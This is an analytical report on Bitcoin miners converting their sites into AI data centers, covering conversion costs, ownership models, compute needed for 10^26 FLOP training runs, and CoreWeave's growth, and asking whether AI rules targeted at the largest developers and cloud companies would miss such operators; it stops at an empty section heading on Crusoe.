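# Bitcoin miners that became AI data-center hosts, and whether rules aimed at the largest AI companies would miss them

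## What an AI data center can reuse from a Bitcoin mine

Since 2024, most of the large listed companies that mine Bitcoin have started turning their sites into AI data centers. As of late 2026, their tenants include CoreWeave (a company that rents out computing power), Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic. In this report, a "former miner" is a company that built its sites to mine Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency and now earns, or has contracted to earn, much of its income from AI computing.

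Converted mines matter for AI policy because some ways of overseeing advanced AI assume that few organisations control the large computing sites. A targeted regime applies rules or chip controls only to the leading AI developers and the largest cloud companies (the hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). This spares everyone else the paperwork, but it works only as long as no one else controls enough computing power to train a leading model, or rents that much to someone who would train one. That was a fairly safe assumption in 2023. *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, found that technology giants were building most of the large sites and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the cloud market (Pilz and Heim, 2023). Former miners might add to the number of companies that such a regime would need to cover. Whether they do depends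 on what they own and run after converting, which depends in turn on how much of a mine can be reused for AI.

### How mining works, and why it pays less than it did

In Bitcoin mining, computers around the world repeatedly run the same short calculation on different inputs. Whoever first gets a result below a set threshold adds the next block of transactions to the public ledger and collects newly issued bitcoin plus fees. When more machines join, the network makes the threshold harder to hit, so the total payout stays roughly fixed and each machine's share shrinks. Serious miners use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that do only this calculation.

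A wrong guess leaves nothing worth saving, so a miner can switch off at any moment and lose only the income for the hours it is off. Electricity is almost the whole running cost, as Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, points out, and owners generally regard the machines as disposable. Miners therefore went where power was cheap. In Texas they also learned to shut down when the price spiked, a habit that Tyler Page, chief executive of the miner Cipher, describes in an interview with Harper (2025), in *Can bitcoin miners use AI bottlenecks to their advantage?*

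About every four years, the Bitcoin network halves the number of new coins per block. The halving in April 2024 cut it from 6.25 to 3.125. Miners' combined revenue then falls unless the price of bitcoin or transaction fees rise enough to make up for it. Miners also have to keep buying more efficient ASICs to stay competitive, according to the asset manager VanEck (2026).

Mining revenue is usually measured by hashprice, the revenue a miner can expect per day for each petahash per second (PH/s) of computing power. A petahash is a million billion guesses. Hashprice averaged about $55 in the third quarter of 2025 and fell below $35 that November, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Mining Q3 Look-Back and 2026 Outlook* (2025). Listed miners had median total costs of about $44.8 at the time. On 6 December 2026 hashprice was $19.04, a record low.

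*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) compares the daily earnings and electricity costs of two mining machines, with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A recent Antminer S21 XP earns $5.14 and uses $4.37 of electricity, leaving 77 cents. An older S19K Pro earns $2.28 and uses $3.31, losing $1.03. These figures exclude repairs and the price of the machines.

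Data center capacity is measured in megawatts (MW), and one megawatt runs about 274 of the newer machines. At the December hashprice, they bring in roughly $515,000 a year and use $438,000 of electricity, which leaves about $77,000. Hut 8, a former miner, expects around $2 million per megawatt a year from an AI lease it announced the same week, based on the figures in EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*. However, it first has to put up a far more expensive building.

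Few pure miners remain. In June 2025 Harper named four leading listed miners without an AI business: CleanSpark, MARA, BitFuFu and Cango. PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 CleanSpark had signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, and that Core Scientific, one of the first miners to convert, planned to stop mining altogether by 31 December. Revenue has shifted toward AI less evenly than announcements have. Ansari (2026) collected analysts' forecasts in February that AI and other high-performance computing would supply about 70% of 2026 revenue at IREN, Core Scientific and TeraWulf, but 34% at Cipher, 15% at HIVE and 13% at Riot.

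### What stays and what goes

A company that converts a mine keeps the land and its industrial zoning, the line from the high-voltage grid, and the substation, where transformers step the voltage down. Most important, it keeps the right to draw a certain number of megawatts, and usually its contract to buy the power.

These rights can come with conditions. Soluna, a small miner with sites in Texas, needed an investor's consent to send power from two of its mines to new AI buildings. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it would give the investor $10 million in cash and stakes of 8 to 9.5% in three planned AI projects to remove that condition. The details come from Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), a machine-written article based on company filings.

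An AI data center can't reuse the mining machines, because an ASIC that can only make Bitcoin guesses cannot do the arithmetic needed to train a neural network. AI developers mostly train on GPUs, a more flexible type of processor that comes mainly from Nvidia.

Getting the machines out can cost more than the mine did. Hut 8 housed mining machines for American Bitcoin, which it majority-owns, and has agreed to pay up to $460 million to get the space back, according to CP24's *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026). American Bitcoin expects about $243.4 million for the first batch of machines, most of it in monthly payments over three years, according to CoinLab's *American Bitcoin to get up to $460M from Hut 8* (2026). Basis Desk ties that batch to roughly 200 MW, which is consistent with the 210 MW or so that the machines would draw at the fleet's average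 efficiency. Hut 8 is therefore paying around $1.2 million per megawatt for an empty site, while American Bitcoin keeps its machines and can use them elsewhere. Two unrelated companies might have settled on a different price, since this one was agreed between a parent and its subsidiary, though a committee of independent directors approved it on American Bitcoin's side.

Most of the buildings are not much use either. Smolaks describes mines without proper server racks, without spare power or cooling equipment, and without batteries or generators to keep them running when the grid fails. Some owners keep their machines outdoors under a roof.

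Heat is the biggest problem. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* estimates that a rack of current top-end GPUs draws 120 to 180 kilowatts, which is as much as 33 to 49 of those S21 XP miners. Above roughly 30 to 40 kilowatts per rack, air cannot remove the heat, and the operator has to pipe liquid to the chips themselves. That takes pumps, heat exchangers and a cooling plant that almost no mine has. Smolaks notes that Nvidia intends to ship racks that draw even more power, over 500 kilowatts each, by the end of 2027.

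The on-site electrical equipment may need replacing too. GPUs working on one job tend to start and stop together, and *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, from the engineering society ASHRAE, warns that the resulting spikes in demand can trip older breakers. The building also needs very fast links between racks, because GPUs training a single model exchange data constantly, while mining machines exchange very little. It needs good fiber to the outside world as well, which a former mine may lack because miners chose their sites for power rather than closeness to network hubs.

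Not every mine is an air-cooled shed. Hut 8's Vega site, a 205 MW mine switched on in mid-2025, already has racks and direct-to-chip liquid cooling. Hut 8 (2025) says the design narrows the gap between mining and GPU buildings, but it describes Vega as a Tier I facility, the lowest grade on the industry's usual scale for backup and spare equipment.

An AI site's need for backup is less settled than its need for cooling. Developers periodically save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest copy after a power cut. Analysys Mason (2026) estimates that an outage may lose only seconds or minutes of work, so an AI site could do without some of the expensive duplicate equipment found at an ordinary cloud site. If so, a mine's poor reliability is less of a drawback.

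In practice, former miners seem to build to normal standards anyway. Smolaks cites Applied Digital's first AI building in Ellendale, North Dakota, whose design includes two separate grid feeds, spare cooling machinery and 360,000 gallons of stored chilled water. One likely reason is that landlords want buildings that suit more than one use. Page told Harper that Cipher was designing for both training and inference (running a finished model for its users), and a company serving users is less willing to tolerate power cuts than one training a model.

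### Why the grid connection is worth so much

So a conversion keeps the land, the substation and the right to draw electricity. These are valuable mainly because grid operators are currently slow to connect new customers.

Texas is the extreme case. By June 2026, large customers had asked the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, for 438 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of new connections, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August the estimate was 474 GW (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The most ERCOT's system has ever carried is 91.1 GW. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT postponed its first round of reviews. Applicants who fail to disclose their owners and finances could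 lose access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

Much of this queue will probably never be built. James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, calls such queues "overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" and blames speculation by developers (Howland, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, 2026). Oncor's figures support this view. The utility, which serves the area around Dallas, has requests for 293 GW from data centers alone, while its system peaked at 33.3 GW in August 2026 (Nexithon Technologies, *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room*, 2026).

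Still, a serious project has to wait while it is sorted from the speculative ones, and in Texas the outcome depends on an audit due in December 2026. The owner of a working mine already has a grid connection. If the audit removes most of the speculators, that advantage will shrink, and former miners that have not yet signed a tenant will have less to offer.

A mine with a grid connection still needs workers to convert it, and they may be hard to find. Chris Totin, Cipher's head of construction, told Harper that data center businesses expected to grow by 12 to 30% a year while the construction workforce grew by 1%. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 137 Bitcoin mines in the country in 2023. CARNM's *Data center developers are zeroing in on a new target* (2026) cites this figure but cautions that not all of the mines will suit AI.

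### The cost of converting 100 megawatts

The clearest public figures come from Nazar Khan, co-founder and chief operating officer of the former miner TeraWulf, whom Harper quoted in June 2025. Khan said TeraWulf had spent about $0.5 million per megawatt to build a Bitcoin mine and was spending $7 million to $8 million per megawatt on a building for AI. Its customer was spending another $30 million to $40 million per megawatt on GPUs and related equipment.

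For a site of 100 MW this gives:

- about $50 million for the original mine
- $700 million to $800 million for the AI building
- $3 billion to $4 billion for the tenant's equipment

The two AI items total $3.7 billion to $4.8 billion, in line with Khan's remark that such a project could exceed $4 billion to $5 billion. Two years earlier, Pilz and Heim gave similar figures per megawatt: $5 million to $15 million for an ordinary data center without its computers, as little as $0.5 million for a mine, and about $32 million for Nvidia's H100 chips.

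The whole original mine thus cost a little over 1% of what the AI site costs, and the conversion discards part of it. Starting from a mine saves time but hardly any money. The tenant's equipment is worth four or five times as much as the building that houses it, which suggests that the tenant matters more at such a site than the host does.

Some of the power from a grid connection goes to cooling, power conversion and other overheads, however, and the rest, called IT power, is available to the computers. Pilz and Heim put IT power at 70 to 90% of the total for data centers in general, though Google had cut the losses from cooling and conversion to about 5% at its best sites. At Pilz and Heim's figure of nearly 800 H100s per megawatt of IT power, a 100 MW connection would support roughly 55,000 to 71,000 of these chips. The range was not measured at converted mines, which could do better with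 new liquid cooling or worse in a hot climate. Companies also differ in which kind of power they report. Hut 8 states the capacity behind its leases as power from the grid, while the figure for Core Scientific's contract with CoreWeave is IT power, so the same number of megawatts means fewer chips for Hut 8.

Pilz and Heim found in 2023 that good builders finished large data centers in under a year. Hut 8's lease of 1 December 2026 covers about 200 MW of grid capacity that is already live, and American Bitcoin has 45 days from the removal notice to clear out its machines, according to Basis Desk. Hut 8 aims to finish in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after signing, according to EconoTimes. That is a company target for the first AI building Hut 8 constructs in-house, so a delay would not be very surprising.

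### Who owns, who runs and who uses the chips

A converted mine can involve four parties. The site owner holds the land, the grid connection and usually the building. The chip owner legally owns the AI chips. The cloud operator runs the chips and sells computing time on them. The AI developer trains or runs models on them. One company can fill all four roles, as Google does in its own data centers. The roles can also be split among four companies, for instance when a finance company owns the chips and leases them to the cloud operator.

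Former miners have three ways of earning money from AI, and these differ in how many of the roles they take on.

| Business model | What the former miner provides | What the customer provides | Roles of the former miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing a site | Land, power and a building, often an empty shell | Chips, and often the cooling and other fittings | Site owner |
| Colocation | Space, power and cooling in a finished data center | Chips and the people who run them | Site owner |
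| Selling computing on its own GPUs | Everything, including the chips | Only the work to run | Site owner, chip owner and cloud operator |

The first two are hard to tell apart. Khan said a powered shell, which a hyperscaler then fits out itself, costs the owner "a couple million bucks per megawatt", far less than a finished AI building. But a landlord can also build the complete data center and lease it to a tenant who pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes on top of the rent. Hut 8's new lease works this way.

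The third model, running one's own GPUs, brings in much more per megawatt. Harper put annual income per megawatt at $1 million to $4 million for housing other companies' equipment and more than $10 million for running one's own. The owner of the GPUs also has to raise $30 million to $40 million per megawatt, by Khan's figures, and bears the loss if the chips become obsolete sooner than planned. By mid-2025, TeraWulf, Cipher and Core Scientific had chosen to house other companies' chips, while IREN and HIVE bought their own.

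For a targeted regime, this choice matters more than the number of mines that convert. A former miner that leases a site or offers colocation can lock the doors and cut the power, but it does not decide what the chips compute. If its tenant is Microsoft, the computing power stays with a company that any targeted regime would cover, but a smaller cloud company may not be covered. A former miner that buys its own GPUs becomes a new cloud operator and can sell time on them to developers who are not on any regulator's list.

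## How large a site frontier-scale training needs

A former miner that runs its own GPUs weakens rules aimed at the largest AI companies only if it has enough GPUs. That could mean enough to train a model above a fixed legal threshold, commonly 10^26 FLOP, or enough to match the largest AI sites in use. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of them.) Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 31 MW of IT power. Matching the largest sites takes about 40 times as much power, so a mid-sized mine can be big enough to reach the threshold but still much smaller than those sites.

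### Reaching 10^26 FLOP

The calculation needs four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the same formula to work out where its models stand under the EU's AI Act. Utilisation, the share of their peak performance that chips achieve, is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

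Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If it averages 35% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 operations, about 2.7 × 10^21. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need roughly 37,000 chips to finish in 90 days.

Most new sites use chips faster than the H100, so comparisons between sites use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates this figure for large AI data centers, including Helios, a former Bitcoin mine in Texas that now houses CoreWeave's chips. In *Coreweave Helios*, Epoch AI puts the first converted building at 160,000 H100-equivalents on 132 MW of IT power, and expected it to be fully running by 30 August 2026.

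That is about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about 50% more than the roughly 800 actual H100s that Pilz and Heim calculated in 2023. At this density, 37,000 H100-equivalents need 31 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.4 MW of total power for each megawatt of IT power at sites not run by hyperscalers, so the site would need 43 MW from the grid. A 100 MW grid connection would support about 87,000 H100-equivalents and a training run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

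The answer moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Precision, utilisation and duration | H100-equivalents needed for 10^26 FLOP | IT power at Helios's density | FLOP from 160,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 35%, 90 days | 37,000 | 31 MW | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit, 35%, 90 days | 19,000 | 15 MW | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit, 21%, 90 days | 62,000 | 51 MW | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit, 65%, 90 days | 20,000 | 17 MW | 8.0 × 10^26 |
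| 16-bit, 35%, 30 days | 111,000 | 92 MW | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit, 35%, 270 days | 12,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The 16-bit assumption is probably too cautious. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. The real gain is probably somewhat less than double, because developers usually keep some of the calculation at higher precision.

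Published utilisation figures vary widely. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian language model, gives an average of 21% for the main stage of training, with a peak of 31%. *Thomson*'s totals for its larger model imply about 65%. Training each model took less than a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, so these figures are weak evidence of the utilisation a leading developer achieves on a large cluster. Epoch assumed 30% for a hypothetical giant run.

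Epoch AI found that many training runs now last more than 100 days. It expects run lengths to grow more slowly in future, because a developer that spends most of a year on one run risks finishing with an outdated model. Its forecasts allow for runs of two to nine months.

None of these changes alone would keep Helios's first building below 10^26 FLOP. It would take a combination, such as a 30-day run at 21% utilisation and 16-bit precision, which comes to 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

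A developer can also calculate the total as roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. By this method, 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens give about 10^26 FLOP. A site owner or cloud operator usually knows neither number, so it can only estimate from the hardware what a customer could have trained.

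### The largest sites in use

Epoch AI's estimates for November 2026 put these five sites at the top:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

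The sites rank differently by power than by computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's chips there perform less computation per megawatt.

Assuming 16-bit precision and 35% utilization, as above, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days and about 4 × 10^27 in 90 days. Helios's first building has 11% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the capacity of Lake Mariner, a mine that TeraWulf has been converting, rising to 293,000 H100-equivalents on 31 October 2026, which is 20% of Colossus 2's.

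Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The November figures fit that trend, as the record has doubled almost four times since September 2024, when it was 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

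If a site doesn't expand, its size relative to the record holder therefore halves every seven months. Even a site that expands may fall behind. Epoch projects that Helios will have 638,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, a year after it expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million.

The legal threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, while each new generation of chips needs fewer megawatts to reach it. GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass it, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The threshold now covers quite a few developers, and a growing number of sites could support a training run that crosses it.

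### How Epoch AI sizes a site from outside

Few companies publish how many chips they have at each site, so most of these figures are estimates. Epoch finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for their permits. A data center usually needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and size.

Analysts estimate a site's IT power mainly from its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and at most modern AI sites the equipment that removes it stands outdoors or on the roof. Analysts count the cooling units and fans in high-resolution images and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The model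 gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

Epoch uses the type of chip to convert a site's power into computing capacity. If the company has not disclosed the type, Epoch infers it from what the chip owner was buying about three months earlier. Epoch then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the chip's 8-bit speed.

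Epoch AI checks one kind of evidence against another where possible. In September 2025 it counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW. Its *Colossus 2* notes that SpaceX's later stock market filing described the first cluster there as about 110,000 processors and 210 MW.

The method can go wrong. Epoch first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of its size, because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. They now think their estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell Helios from Colossus 2, but the table could easily have sites with similar estimates in the wrong order.

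Gaps in Epoch's database matter more for converted mines. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that the database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It says it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and a site a third that size can reach 10^26 FLOP in three months. Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips. Epoch listed Microsoft as the user of Helios in its June 2026 data, but its July page lists OpenAI and marks this as speculative.

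### The largest training runs

A developer doesn't necessarily need the largest site to train a leading model. The site size it needs depends on how large its training runs are, which companies rarely disclose.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate relies on public statements from its developer, xAI, and Epoch AI calls those statements "often vague". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026. This is probably too low, because Grok 4 came out a year earlier and training compute has been growing about fivefold a year.

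Another estimate comes from the sites themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure summit on 12 March 2026 that the company was training a model at Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world. Epoch AI puts the site at about 250,000 H100-equivalents that month. If OpenAI used all of them for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the run used 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision or 1.3 × 10^27 at 8-bit.

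Grok 5 may be larger. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training it at Colossus 2 in May. The site then had about 556,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision. But SpaceX was also starting to rent capacity there to Anthropic, so Grok 5's training probably didn't use the whole site.

A reasonable guess is that the largest training runs of 2026 used around 10^27 FLOP, give or take a factor of three. Finishing a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days takes about 186,000 H100-equivalents and 153 MW of IT power at 8-bit precision, or 372,000 H100-equivalents and 307 MW at 16-bit. Lake Mariner, with 210 MW, falls within this power range, and Helios's first building is just below the range. By this measure, converted mines look much closer to the frontier than they do when compared with Colossus 2.

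The largest sites now have more computing power than the largest known training runs use, partly because developers also need chips for other work, such as serving users and testing training methods. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best way to train a model. The biggest run also doesn't always produce the best model. According to the same article, Grok 4's developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

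A skilled developer could train a leading model on a moderately sized site rented from a former miner, but a company without a good training recipe could end up with a mediocre model from the same site.

### Links within and between sites

The formula assumes all the chips can work on one model. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of data. Each group works out how the parameters should change, then the groups combine their results and update every copy before the next batch begins. If the network is slow, the chips sit idle at every step while they wait for the combined results.

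Epoch usually treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Some chips at a site may therefore lack fast links to the others, so Epoch's totals are an upper limit on what one training run could use.

A developer can also split a run between distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines an extreme case, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP over about 100 days, using 10 GW spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, and the sites must exchange results within a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5%. Light travels the 4,800 km of fiber in 24 milliseconds. Most of the exchange time goes to sending data, because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. The links between neighbouring sites would need to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times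 the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

Even so, Epoch estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The ordinary internet would be too slow, since a business connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the results for a model of only 560 million parameters in under a second.

Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Still, Epoch expects companies to prefer single large campuses when they can get enough power for one. Splitting training across sites means more links and so more failures, makes the software harder to run, and requires permits for the fiber in every state it crosses.

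Splitting a training run across sites makes size less of an obstacle for former miners, since three 100 MW sites could together support a run that none could manage alone in the same time. But somebody has to control the chips at all three and pay for dedicated fiber between them, which a large cloud operator or developer can do far more easily than a small landlord. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Pilz and Heim similarly argue that fears of losing track of computing power are overstated, because splitting adds data centers without adding many owners. Their argument applies to converted mines if the new site owners house chips for the same few companies, but applies less well if they buy their own chips.

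### Power for months at a time

A training run needs electricity for months, though it can survive short interruptions. Epoch cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Even if all 22 hours fell within one 90-day run, the run would lose only about 1% of its time, plus any unsaved work. A contract that let the grid operator cut the power for days would be much harder to accept, since billions of dollars' worth of chips would sit idle.

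Over days and weeks, training draws power more predictably than serving users does, because demand from users rises and falls.

### Why a site built for serving may not suit training

When a company serves a finished model, each copy runs on a small group of chips, sometimes a single rack, and answers requests independently of the other copies. The owner of a site meant only for serving can therefore spend less on the network between racks, and may choose chips more for how fast they read from memory than for how fast they do arithmetic. The two abilities do not grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore differ considerably in how well they can train a model, and adding a better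 network later means rewiring a site whose chips are already earning money.

However, serving and training have become less distinct. Developers now do much of their training by having the model attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model. Most of that work is generating text, as in serving, and it is easier to spread over many sites than the earlier stage, in which the model learns from a fixed body of data. It also leaves most of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. *EngGPT2* reports utilisation well below 10% for these later stages. A converted mine with a modest network might be a bad place to train a large model from scratch but still do a large share of the work that turns it into a leading one.

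## CoreWeave and Crusoe: earlier miners that became major AI operators

CoreWeave and Crusoe both started in cryptocurrency mining and moved into AI before most listed Bitcoin miners did. CoreWeave now rents out computing on its own chips and had more than 1.7 GW of power running in September 2026. Crusoe builds data centers, including the Abilene campus in Texas where OpenAI trains models, and has a smaller business renting out GPUs. Of the two, only CoreWeave is a clear example of a mining company becoming a cloud operator at frontier scale, because another company owns the chips at Abilene.

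### Why an Ethereum miner could switch

CoreWeave began in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation, according to its March 2025 *Prospectus*. It mined Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, on Nvidia GPUs. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, and the company began renting its GPUs to other businesses. It took the name CoreWeave in December 2019.

Bitcoin's calculation is short and needs almost no memory, so an ASIC can hold many copies of one small circuit, and a GPU can't compete. Ethereum's designers chose a calculation that was harder to speed up this way. For each guess, a machine had to read dozens of randomly chosen pieces of a file several gigabytes in size, so its speed depended mostly on how fast it could read from memory. GPUs already had large, fast memory for drawing graphics. Manufacturers eventually sold ASICs for Ethereum, but their advantage over GPUs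 was much smaller, and many miners kept using GPUs.

The owner of a GPU can move it from mining to film effects or neural networks by changing the software. Smolaks notes that some miners were already renting out GPUs for research and rendering before they turned to AI.

In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using miners, a change known as the Merge. Holders of its currency now put up coins as a deposit for the right to add blocks. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) dates CoreWeave's focus on AI to the period after the Merge, though by then the company had been renting out GPUs for about three years.

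CoreWeave's old mining cards probably mattered little to its later growth. Ethereum miners mostly used consumer graphics cards, and the connections between them were far too slow for training a large model. In the summer of 2022, CoreWeave spent about $100 million on H100s, six times its revenue for that year. It kept some customers and its experience of running GPUs, and bought nearly everything else new.

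CoreWeave didn't convert mines either. Its existing data centers are in leased buildings, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Some of the landlords are former miners, including Core Scientific, which CoreWeave tried and failed to buy in 2025. Most of today's Bitcoin miners have sites and need somebody else's chips, the reverse of the position CoreWeave was in.

### Chips, loans and a first large customer

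Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in April 2023 and another $2 billion in January 2026. It also rents computing from the company, making it CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and customer. According to the prospectus, Nvidia is interested in CoreWeave partly because it helps diversify Nvidia's customer base. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, benefits from having large buyers that don't and has a commercial reason to help new cloud operators grow.

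CoreWeave paid for most of its GPUs with borrowed money. A customer signs a multiyear contract that requires it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Lenders then advance money against the contract and the GPUs. CoreWeave buys the GPUs, installs them in a rented building and repays the loan out of the customer's payments. In August 2023 a group led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone lent CoreWeave $2.3 billion with H100s as collateral. By the end of 2024 CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in debt backed by its assets, according to Fortune (2025).

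The safety of these loans depends on the customer behind them, and CoreWeave's first very large customer was Microsoft. The revenue shares in the prospectus imply that Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $80 million in 2023 and nearly $1.2 billion in 2024, or 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue. Microsoft, a hyperscaler, therefore did much to finance a new competitor.

CoreWeave also needed people who could make thousands of GPUs work together. The company says a cluster of 32,000 GPUs can need about 600 miles of fiber cable and 80,000 connections, and that parts fail often enough to interrupt training. It puts typical utilisation at 35 to 45% of peak performance and its own advantage at up to about 20%, though the latter is a sales claim based on internal tests. There is also some outside evidence of skill. In June 2023, an H100 cluster at CoreWeave completed a standard industry training test in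 11 minutes, a record at the time.

### CoreWeave's size in late 2026

CoreWeave went public in March 2025 at $40 a share, in a $1.5 billion offering. The table combines figures from its prospectus and annual report with later figures.

| Date | Data centers | Power running | Power contracted, including running | Contracted future revenue | Revenue for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 3 | not published | not published | not published | $16 million |
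| End of 2023 | 10 | about 70 MW | not published | $9.9 billion | $229 million |
| End of 2024 | 32 | over 360 MW | about 1,300 MW | $15.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| End of 2025 | 43 | over 850 MW | about 3,100 MW | $66.8 billion | $5.1 billion |
| September 2026 | about 51 | over 1,700 MW | over 4,600 MW | $132.5 billion | $13.0–13.3 billion (forecast) |

The latest power figures come from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, in the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026). The latest revenue figures come from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). About 2,900 MW of CoreWeave's contracted power was not yet running. More than 1,300 MW of the contracted power is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, and CoreWeave has not disclosed how much of that overseas power is running.

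CoreWeave says in its annual report that nine of the ten leading AI model providers use its cloud. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract in September 2025 and added $21 billion in April 2026. OpenAI's contracts total $22.4 billion, and Anthropic signed in April 2026 for capacity to serve its Claude models. CoreWeave also depends less on one buyer. At the end of 2025, no customer made up more than 35% of its contracted future revenue, compared with 85% a year earlier.

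A targeted regime would already cover most of these customers, but probably not Jane Street, a trading firm that committed $6 billion to CoreWeave's cloud in April 2026. CoreWeave earned roughly $9 million per megawatt, annualized, in the third quarter of 2026. At that price, $6 billion would pay for about 130 MW for five years, the average length of CoreWeave's contracts. A site with that much IT power and current chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. The terms of the deal may well differ, and nothing suggests that Jane Street plans a run that large. Still, a company that appears on no list of AI developers can evidently rent enough computing power to do it.

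CoreWeave's growth has left it with about $46.9 billion of debt. Interest cost $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the company's adjusted operating income. Some of its bonds were yielding over 16%, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing at such rates by the parent company through 2027.

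CoreWeave's customers are funding part of its spending. The company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that most of its capital for 2027 would come from customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia.

### Crusoe and the Abilene campus

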